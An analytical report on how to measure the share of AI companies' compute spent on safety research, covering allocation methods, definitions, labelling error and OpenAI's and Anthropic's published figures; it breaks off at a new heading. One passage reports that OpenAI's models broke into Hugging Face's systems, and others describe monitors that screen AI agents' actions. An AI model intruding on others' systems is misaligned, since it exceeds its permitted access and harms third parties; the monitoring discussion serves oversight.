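The closest published work concerns emissions from data centres, where many users also share large overheads. In *Fair-CO2*, Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) treat the Shapley value as the correct way to divide these emissions among jobs. They point out that the shares add up to the total, identical jobs get equal shares, and a job that causes no emissions gets none. The method also lets them divide a large problem into smaller ones and add up the results.

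One study simulated 10,000 work schedules, each with at most 22 jobs, and compared simpler rules with the Shapley result. Charging in proportion to use was off by about 80% on average. Charging more per unit when demand was high reduced the error to 31%, and the study's own approximation reduced it to 19%. These errors are distances from the Shapley value, so they measure unfairness only if one accepts that value as the standard. The tests used ordinary processors and invented schedules, not clusters that train AI models.

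The simple rule did so badly because it ignores timing. The number of machines a data centre needs depends on its busiest period, so a job that runs during that period causes more of the cost. Suppose capability work needs 90 chips by day and 30 at night, and safety work needs 10 chips for either the day or the night. Safety work uses 7.7% of the total chip-hours in both cases. If it runs at night, the company needs no extra chips, and safety work's Shapley charge is 5 of the 90 chips, or 5.6%. If it runs by day, the company needs 100 chips, and the charge is 10 of them, or 10%.

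This lesson also applies to a company that runs research on chips its customers don't use at night. It matters less for a research cluster that always has jobs waiting, as Meta's did, because giving one team time on the chips at any hour takes it from another team.

Han and colleagues also found that programs sharing a server slow each other down unequally. In one pair, one program took 87% longer than it would have alone, and the other took 39% longer. Charging by time charges the first program for a delay its neighbour caused. This could inflate the share of compute a company appears to commit to safety, because a safety job takes more chip-hours when other teams' work slows it down.

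An exact Shapley calculation needs the cost of every possible combination of users, and each additional user doubles the number of combinations. With 20 teams, there are over a million. Approximations make large cases practical. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides responsibility for a power grid's emissions among thousands of parties within five minutes. With only two purposes, safety and capabilities, there are few combinations, and the difficulty is finding the cost of each. Han and colleagues could calculate the cost of any group of jobs from the machines and energy it would need, but there is no comparable way to calculate the cost of the model a safety team would have trained on its own.

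### Spreading a model over its lifetime

A base model also serves projects that begin long after its training ends, so a company could spread the model's 100 units over ten months of use, at 10 units a month. Google similarly spreads the emissions from making its equipment over four years to match its financial accounts, although the equipment usually lasts much longer. Spreading the compute would prevent the jump in the first section's example, where safety's share rose just because a large run had ended. But the company has to guess how long the model will remain in use. If it replaces the model after five months, it must charge the remaining 50 units at once or revise the earlier figures.

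Reporting joint compute separately would avoid much of this trouble. Urista recommends keeping overhead on its own line and dividing it by a stated policy, and the same approach works for base models. If the invented company reported 10 units for safety, 50 for capabilities and 100 for the base model, readers could calculate both the 6.25% and the 16.7%. They would need the company's 40-unit estimate, and the reasons for it, only to check a Shapley or stand-alone share.

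## What counts as compute spent on safety research?

To report 10 units of safety compute and 50 of capability compute, a company must first decide which jobs count as safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies could report three categories: AI R&D, safety R&D and inference for outside customers. Many jobs could count as either AI R&D or safety R&D, depending on how the company classifies them.

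### Team, intent, activity or effect

The easiest method is to classify each job by the team that ran it, because the company only has to decide which of its teams are safety teams. But a reorganisation changes the result. If the engineers who train models to refuse harmful requests move into the safety department, measured safety compute rises even though they still run the same jobs.

A company can instead ask researchers to state the purpose of each job. This counts safety work done by other teams, but it relies on self-reports, and researchers could describe the same run as "test whether longer reasoning makes the model more honest" or "train the model to reason for longer".

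Classifying jobs by kind of activity relies less on motives. The company lists safety activities and checks each job's code and data against the list. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), which describes Anthropic's figures, gives three examples of safety work: alignment (making a model behave as people intend), interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal calculations) and evaluations. Such names can be too broad. "Evaluation" covers testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but also testing how well it writes software.

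The last method classifies work by its effects, counting it as safety research if it improves models' safety more than their capabilities. This is closest to what most people want to know, but the two effects have no common unit, and nobody knows either of them when the job runs. The strict rule proposed by Dean and Larsen avoids the comparison, but still requires knowing whether a job has any positive effect on capabilities. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little provided that nobody can get large capability gains from compute the company has classed as something else.

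Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that can be used to slow AI development, and they set three tests for it. Restricting the compute it covers should slow progress substantially, it should still work when companies reframe what they do, and experts should largely agree on how it classifies a given activity. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would pass all three. They exempt some "narrow safety activities" so that companies can still use compute to improve safety, but they would consider dropping the exemption if it proved hard to adjudicate. Dropping it wouldn't work for measuring safety effort, because every company's safety share would then be zero.

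### Where the methods disagree

Suppose a company has separate teams for safety research, model training and security. The table gives plausible answers about whether each kind of work would count as safety compute.

| Work | By team | By stated intent | By kind of activity | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | No | Partly | No | Mostly no |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
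| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear until later |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the results change decisions |
| Monitoring of AI agents | No | Yes | Only if the list includes daily operations | Mixed |
| Security | No | Yes | Only if the list includes security | Mostly yes |
| Automated safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project |

Training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse requests get separate rows, but a developer may do both in one run, using a mixture of examples. If 5% of the examples concern refusals, the developer could count 5% of the run's compute as safety compute. Someone could object that following instructions is a safety property too, since a model that follows them incorrectly can do damage.

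Interpretability research is hard to classify by effect because its effects become clear only later. A finding about a model's inner workings might help people detect deception, or it might help engineers train the next model more cheaply. A company that classifies by effect would have to revise its figures years later.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Testers need the model's best performance, so they may give it tools or extra training, and that preparation looks much like capability research. A hacking test also partly measures programming skill, so capability researchers can use the score to track their own progress. Dean and Larsen classify evaluations as internal inference, which they then divide according to whether the work significantly affects capabilities.

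Monitoring uses more compute as the agents being monitored do more work. Mint reports that every action by the AI agents on Anthropic's main internal platform passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. If monitoring takes, say, 5 chip-hours for every 100 that agents use on capability research, a company that counts monitoring as safety would see its safety compute rise whenever it ran more capability agents. Dean and Larsen would log monitoring as its own type of work, with a pointer to the jobs being monitored, so that a reader could see how much of it was for capability research.

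A definition can easily change when others report it. Infobae and Mint describe Anthropic's shares of 6% and 12% as safety work, but Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity.

Some security work, such as protecting a model from theft, doesn't make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues group security research with safety research, and also note that AI systems that find software vulnerabilities can help both defenders and attackers. A project to train such a system would therefore count as safety research by its stated intent, but probably as capability work by its effect. IFP goes further and includes research that makes society more resilient among the ways to make automated AI research safer. On that view, a company might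 count the compute it spent on repairing flaws in public software as safety compute.

Safety research done by AI agents is the newest case that is hard to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project from April 2026 in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the task's performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The $18,000 counts as safety compute whether we classify it by team, intent or activity. The compute used to make agents good enough to do such research is harder to classify, because the same agents could do capability research.

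### Safety work that also raises capabilities

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for a strict definition. The title means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. To find where this could happen, the researchers tested whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models and gave each model a single capability score.

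Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on safety, the correlation is 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones give about 0%, and a negative value means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers use to test alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training compute. The figures for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, were 62.1% and 61.5%. Some of the best base models, which had not gone through chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

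A company could turn this into a rule by counting a project as safety only if the benchmark it tries to improve has a low correlation with capability. The rule would replace a dispute about motives with a measurement, which is useful because Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would pass. But 26 models is a small sample. If we treat them as independent, an observed correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%, so a company couldn't reliably tell which side of the 40% line such a benchmark falls on. Many safety projects also have no benchmark, and the correlation measures how existing models differ, not what a particular experiment did. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

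Research that improves capabilities can still have a safety benefit. If a training method halves the number of dangerous answers and also makes the model more popular, users are still safer. Ren and colleagues distrust a similar intuitive argument, which holds that alignment deserves attention even if it improves with capability, because in unfamiliar situations a model may keep its skills but lose its good behaviour. They answer that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't measure them. That is a good objection to the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether alignment research that targets those failures is valuable.

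I find the reply convincing as a claim about what safety work is worth.

As with the marginal rule, the strict view still makes sense for a pledge because the company would have paid for commercially useful training anyway.

A strict definition can also miss much safety work, because it happens inside ordinary teams. Staff who prepare training data may remove instructions for making weapons, and those who train the model for release may teach it to admit uncertainty. Counting by team leaves this work out. Dean and Larsen's rule might too, since they name data filtering as a typical capability activity. A company that wanted a higher figure could move this work into a separate safety team, even if the work did more good where it was.

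### Rules for mixed work

Once a company accepts that some work serves both ends, it needs a rule for counting it. Take the invented company's 840,000 research chip-hours, and suppose that the jobs with some safety benefit divide as follows:

- 42,000 chip-hours served safety only.
- 21,000 served mainly safety, in a ratio of 75 to 25.
- 21,000 served safety and capabilities equally.
- 42,000 served mainly capabilities, in a ratio of 75 to 25.

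| Rule | Safety chip-hours | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Count all work with any safety benefit | 126,000 | 15.0% |
| Go by main purpose, with ties as safety | 84,000 | 10.0% |
| Split each job by its ratio | 78,750 | 9.4% |
| Go by main purpose, with ties as capability | 63,000 | 7.5% |
| Count only work with no capability benefit | 42,000 | 5.0% |

Splitting a job's compute between safety and capabilities looks the fairest, but someone has to choose the ratio, and few researchers could justify 75 to 25 over 60 to 40. Classifying each job by its main purpose needs only a rough judgement, but it gives teams a reason to attach a capability experiment to a slightly larger safety job so that the whole job counts as safety.

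Anthropic counts ties between safety and capability as capability work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. How cautious this rule is depends on how much work the company considers tied. In the example, the rule lowers the safety share by a quarter, but it would have no effect if staff described every close case as mainly safety.

Westover and Sheffield prefer to over-count capabilities, which also supports counting work as capabilities when it fits both categories equally well. For a safety pledge, this rule guards against exaggerating the amount of safety work. It is less suitable for estimating a company's total safety work, where over-counting and under-counting safety matter equally.

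### Labelling as measurement

People or language models have to apply any definition to thousands of jobs, and they will make mistakes. Dean and Larsen propose a mix of human and AI classification, and want companies to publish an estimated error rate. Language models already do similar sorting. To measure how much research Claude does, Anthropic had Claude models study and rate about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

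Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is the fraction of true safety compute that the labeller marks as safety, and specificity is the fraction of other compute that the labeller correctly marks as other. The observed share combines the safety work that the labeller caught with the other work that it mislabelled:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

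Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labeller with 80% sensitivity finds that 6% of research compute went to safety. These numbers are invented.

| Specificity | True share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% |
| 98% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 0% |

Lowering specificity from 98% to 95% cuts the estimated true share by about three-quarters. Because safety is a small part of the total, even a low error rate on everything else means a lot of other compute is mislabelled as safety. At 95% specificity, mislabelled work makes up 4.9 of the 6 percentage points observed. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 80% to 60% with specificity at 98% raises the estimated true share only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

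The company has to calculate both rates in chip-hours. Suppose 999 capability jobs use 100 chip-hours each and one uses 100,000. If the labeller mislabels only the large one, specificity is 99.9% by number of jobs but 50% by compute.

In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke had to decide which publications counted as safety research. He used a language model to estimate, from the titles, the probability that each of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was about safety, then rounded each probability to yes or no. Rounding can introduce error, since ten titles with a probability of 40% each would add nothing to the count, although about four of them should be about safety. Finke considers the biggest fault to be that every publication counts equally, however much work it took. Readers added that his program had missed a separate website for Anthropic's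 alignment research, and that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Missing the website lowers Anthropic's apparent safety share, while leaving out unpublished capability research raises every company's.

To estimate a labeller's error rates, a company can have experts examine a random sample of jobs and treat their verdicts as correct. Drawing the sample in proportion to compute makes large jobs more likely to appear. Dean and Larsen suggest describing perhaps 30 projects drawn this way from the non-capabilities category. Such a sample can reveal mislabelled capability work, but the company also needs a sample from the capability category to find safety work the labeller missed.

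The samples have to be fairly large. If experts check 380 draws of non-safety compute and find 98% specificity, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. In the example, the true share could then be anywhere from 3.4% to 6.8%, even if the 80% sensitivity is exact.

Experts disagree too, so two of them should label the same jobs without seeing each other's answers. The plain rate of agreement can flatter them. Suppose each marks 6% of the compute as safety and they agree on 92% of it. They would have agreed on 88.7% by chance alone, since both say "other" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

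(92 − 88.7) / (100 − 88.7) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, both experts chose safety for only 2% of the compute, and each chose it for another 4% that the other rejected. This suggests that the definition is unclear, and the company should rewrite it before labelling anything else. Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. For example, two copies of a language model may both mislabel a job because its description is misleading.

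### Work that needs people more than chips

Even if all compute were classified correctly, the share spent on safety research would leave out much of the effort, because reading transcripts, designing tests and working out arguments on paper require skilled people but very little compute.

Chan and colleagues propose other measures, including the number of researchers and how they divide their time. A company can use data it already has to count its researchers, but recording their time would require tracking software, which raises privacy concerns.

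Suppose the invented company has 150 researchers, 30 of them in safety, and each costs $10,000 a week. Safety then has 20% of the researchers but 10% of the research compute. At $1.95 per chip-hour, safety accounts for about 15% of the combined spending on people and chips.

Automation will make safety's share of research compute diverge from its share of researchers. If agents took over the work of 10 safety researchers and used 50,000 extra chip-hours to do it, safety's share of compute would rise from 10% to 15% and its share of researchers would fall from 20% to 14%, even though the company was doing the same amount of safety research.

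## What shares have AI companies promised or reported?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem. In the first paragraph of the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised "this effort" 20% of the compute it had secured so far. Later in the announcement, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment.

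The two sentences differ slightly in what the compute is for. "This effort" comes right after the mention of the new team, so a reader could easily conclude that the compute was for the team. In the longer sentence, it is for a research problem. OpenAI called the team its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute, so compute that another department used on the same problem would also count.

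The words "to date" fix the base at July 2023, so compute OpenAI acquired later doesn't enlarge the promise. Many people thought the promise was larger. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", which made it sound like a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have until 2027. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

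"Secured" is also vague. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips from cloud companies, and a company can secure capacity by contracting for machines that haven't been built yet. The base could therefore be the chips OpenAI was using in July 2023, or those plus everything it had on order.

### What a fifth of the 2023 chips amounts to

The choice of base matters so much because OpenAI's computing capacity grew so fast. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

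A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock is 20,600 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had set aside that many and kept them on the problem, they would have made up 5.3% of its capacity a year later and 1.2% two years later. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the 1.2% could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.6%, even if the 2023 estimate is exactly right.

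The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table applies these readings to Epoch AI's estimates, along with the more generous one, in which the promise grows with the company.

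| Reading | Chips due at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 349,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1–2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then the rest | 1,030–2,060 | 1–2% | 0.3–0.5% | 0.06–0.12% |

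On the last reading, OpenAI would have to provide 14–17% of the 2023 stock in the fourth year, or roughly 14,000 to 18,000 chips. That year ends in July 2027, so nobody could strictly show before then that the company had broken this version of the promise.

The 2023 estimate is for the end of December, almost six months after the announcement. If OpenAI's capacity was already growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2024 and 2025, it was about half as large in July, which would halve every number in the last three rows. Counting chips on order would raise them. If OpenAI had contracted by July 2023 for everything it was using at the end of 2024, a fifth of its secured compute would be 77,200 chips, or 4.4% of its capacity at the end of 2025.

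Even 20,600 chips are a lot for research. Running continuously for a year, they provide about 180 million chip-hours, roughly 65 times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. The Superalignment team had about 25 members left when OpenAI closed it, so each would have had more than 800 chips, or about 200 under the 5% reading. Leike's remark was reasonable for a research team in 2023, but by the end of 2025 the same chips were a very small share of the company's compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 budget. If capacity grows as fast as spending, the 20,600 chips will be about 0.4% of the total.

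### Did the team get its compute?

Kahn's report appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but according to these sources, senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

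The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. They said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute. When he resigned, Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The evidence on the percentage is weaker. Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and his article doesn't include the number of chips the team received. People on a research team know their own budget well but may know less about the total compute the company had secured.

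Their account is still consistent with some readings in the table. A team that never came near 20% of the 2023 stock didn't get 20% every year, but it could have received 5%, or the 1–2% that would fit a plan to provide most of the compute in the last year. Compute that other teams spent on the same problem would also count under the longer sentence, and the sources were talking about only one team. I still doubt that OpenAI was keeping its promise, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year is unlikely to have closed its main team for the work in the first. But the wording was so loose that OpenAI could have defended almost any allocation, and the people meant to receive the chips couldn't work out what it owed them.

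### Altman's new version

In August 2024, Altman restated the promise on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the original promise was 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, and it was for superintelligence alignment alone.

The first change makes the promise much larger if "computing resources" means everything the company has at the time. A fifth of that was 349,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times the 20,600 that the 2023 promise literally covered. The second change makes the promise easier to keep, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests and screening customers' messages for misuse could both count.

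OpenAI would almost certainly need to count safeguards on its products as safety work to reach 20%. According to Epoch AI, it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If 20% of all its compute went to safety and came entirely out of research, safety would take 40% of research compute. A company that also counts product safeguards can reach 20% with a much smaller research effort, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell the two cases apart.

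### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

Another 20% figure, from OpenAI in August 2026, measures the compute added by safety monitoring. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

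An overhead of 20% isn't a share of 20%. If a job costs 100 units and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or 16.7%. Its share of the company's compute also depends on how much work the system covers. If monitored work makes up a fraction f of everything except the monitoring itself, then

monitoring's share = 0.2f / (1 + 0.2f)

Monitoring would take 4.8% of the total if the system covered a quarter of the work, 9.1% if it covered half and 16.7% if it covered everything.

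A company that used this much compute to monitor all its work, and counted monitoring as safety, would be most of the way to the 20% Altman promised before it had done any safety research. Monitoring has some value, since it may stop an agent from attacking someone else's computers. But its purpose is to keep present work under control, while the 2023 promise was about finding methods for much more capable systems.

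The same announcement included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. The share of compute spent on safety would probably have looked unusually high for those two weeks. The safeguard tests would have added to safety compute, and total compute would have fallen if the paused chips stood idle and the total excluded idle time.

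### Anthropic's sample week

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of how it had used its compute from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of its research compute went to safety. Reuters journalist Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had counted ties as capability work.

According to Infobae, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. This suggests that the total includes large training runs, which would lower safety's percentage. If, for example, one such run took 30% of research compute that week and had no safety component, safety's share of the remaining research compute would be 8.6%.

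The choice of week may matter as much, since safety's share of compute rises whenever a large training run stops. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic has disclosed that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But the 6% alone isn't enough to tell whether such a run was on hold that week.

Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, from Israel, quotes Anthropic as saying that it will continue to publish the measurements, so figures for more weeks should follow. A series would be far more informative than a single value, because many of the choices behind the number would stay the same. If Anthropic kept its definition and labelling method, a fall from 6% to 4% over a year would be informative even to a reader who thinks the definition is too narrow or too wide. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies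 agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### Which 12%?

Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, about 12%, which journalists explain differently. Most describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out themselves (Business Today, Infobae, Globes, Soni, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work.

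The first reading is very probably right. The five accounts all draw on one announcement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent accounts would be. But Ghaffary, who alone describes the work as "safety monitoring", also treats 6% and 12% as two values of one quantity that depends on the type of research. EconoTimes is the only source with a different reading, and its short article appeared more than five weeks after the announcement.

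Anthropic's caveat also supports the majority. Soni and Business Today both report that the company called its "figures" or "estimates", in the plural, conservative. Counting ties as capability work lowers a safety share but doesn't affect how much research compute AI systems use, so "conservative" would make no sense for that second quantity.

If 12% is safety's share of AI-driven research, it puts a ceiling on how much research compute went to AI-driven work. Call that fraction a. Safety work by AI then took 12% × a of all research compute, and this can't be more than the 6% that safety took altogether, so a is at most about a half. The rest of the safety compute went to research led by people, and its share there was

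(6% − 12% × a) / (1 − a)

If AI-driven work took a quarter of research compute, safety received 4% of the compute for human-led research, and half of all safety compute was AI-driven. If AI-driven work took a tenth, safety received 5.3% of the compute for human-led research, and a fifth of all safety compute was AI-driven. The two readings could both be true, because AI-driven research could have used 12% of research compute and spent 12% of that on safety. In that case, safety's share of human-led research compute was 5.2%.

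Anthropic reported that safety made up 6% of its research compute overall and 12% in AI-driven research. Large training runs may account for the whole difference, so these figures don't show that Anthropic assigns its AI agents to safety twice as often as its people. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute. People run one large training job that takes 50 units and has nothing to do with safety. AI agents and people each spend 25 units on experiments, including 3 on safety. Safety's share is then 6% overall and 12% in AI-driven research, even though people and agents devote the same 12% of their experiment compute to safety.

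OpenAI's overhead figure offers a rough check on Ghaffary's wording. If monitoring agents added as much overhead at Anthropic as OpenAI reports for its own monitoring, the monitors alone would use 16.7% of the compute for AI-driven research and its monitoring combined, more than the 12% Anthropic reported for all safety work. Either Anthropic's monitors use less compute, which is plausible if OpenAI reserves its system for the riskiest jobs, or Anthropic left much of their compute out of the 12%. Either way, "safety monitoring" seems a poor name for what Anthropic measured.

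The confusion could matter for policy. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The first idea requires measuring safety's share, and the second requires measuring AI-driven research's share of the total. Someone who confused the two shares could believe that agents already stay under a limit of, say, 15%, when the published figures are consistent with agents using up to about half.

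### What the share offering adds

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 to sell shares. Its prospectus shows the size of research compute compared with everything else, which the September figures do not. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides this into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $640 million for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The last category is at least 66% of the total, up from at least 52% a year earlier.

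Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of safety's share of all compute. If safety took 6% of research spending throughout the half-year, it cost between $356 million and $394 million, or 4.0–4.4% of all compute spending. The same 6% a year earlier would have been 3.1–3.4%. Safety's share of all compute would have risen by almost a third with no change in the research department's priorities, only because research spending grew faster than the cost of serving customers.

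This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The sample week fell after the half-year ended, spending may not be proportional to chip-hours, and the research category includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its work on one common pool of compute and hasn't explained how it divides the cost between customers' use and its own research. The attribution rule behind the 66% is therefore unknown, and a different rule could change the result by several tenths of a percentage point.

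The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September contained no official figure on safety, The Indian Express reported at the time. The prospectus might have been the natural place for one, since companies face liability for misleading investors. Anthropic told investors in the draft that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

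### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For the other large developers, even the base is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only one to have directly disclosed its capacity over time in units of power. Its own estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
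| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both laboratories belong to companies that also use AI chips for many other purposes. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, and outsiders don't know the proportions. If either company reported a safety share, it would have to specify whether it meant a share of the laboratory's compute or of the whole company's. If DeepMind used 50,000 chips for safety, that would be 3.2% of its compute on the central estimate, with a range of 2.0% to 5.0% across the interval, and a smaller share of all Google's chips.

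SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, has begun to rent computing capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. If SpaceX and Anthropic both counted the rented chips in their total compute, the same hours would appear in two companies' accounts. If SpaceX left them out, SpaceXAI's safety share would rise as soon as SpaceX signed a rental contract.

### Which figures can be compared

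OpenAI promised 20% and Anthropic reported 6%, but these percentages have different bases, and on a common base the order can reverse. OpenAI's literal promise came to 20,600 chips, or 2.4% of its research compute at the end of 2025 if half of its capacity then was for research. On the "20% every year" reading, OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still have devoted a smaller share of its research compute to the promised purpose than Anthropic later reported for safety. Altman's version is far larger than Anthropic's figure on any base, at 20% of all compute against roughly 4%. But he was stating an intention, with a definition that could include nearly anything protective, while Anthropic was reporting a week's use under a rule that excluded ties.

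Dean and Larsen's example of a full disclosure should not be used in such comparisons, because they chose its numbers as an illustration. In the example, research without notable capability effects takes 4% of all compute and capability research takes 64%, so the former is 5.9% of research compute. That is almost exactly Anthropic's figure, but it is not evidence that 6% is typical.

The two companies' figures match most closely for research as a whole. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, and Anthropic spent at least 52% of its compute budget on research and internal use in the first half of that year.

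| Figure | Unit | Base | Period | What counts | Who vouches for it | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Compute | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment | OpenAI; Kahn's sources say its main team never got it | Other figures only after conversion to a common base |
| OpenAI, at least 20% (2024) | Compute | The company's computing resources | Open-ended | All safety efforts | Altman | A future OpenAI report on the same terms |
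| OpenAI, about 20% extra (2026) | Compute cost | The work under monitoring | From August 2026 | Monitoring | OpenAI | Monitoring costs elsewhere, not safety shares |
| Anthropic, about 6% (2026) | Compute | Research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work, without ties | Anthropic; outside evaluators planned | Anthropic's later weeks |
| Anthropic, about 12% (2026) | Compute | AI-driven research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work, without ties | Anthropic; outside evaluators planned | The 6%, allowing for large training runs |
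| Anthropic, at least 66% (2026) | Dollars | All compute and infrastructure | January–June 2026 | Training, research and internal use | Tom's Hardware's estimate from the prospectus | OpenAI's research share, roughly |

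## What can outsiders estimate without a company's records?

Outsiders can't read a company's scheduler logs, but they can sometimes learn how much it spends on compute, and they can estimate the cost of training the models it releases. Epoch AI combines the two to work out how much research compute goes to final training runs:

final-run share = cost of final runs for released models ÷ research compute spending

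The calculation is in dollars because press reports and share-offering documents give spending, not chip-hours or FLOP.

### OpenAI in 2024

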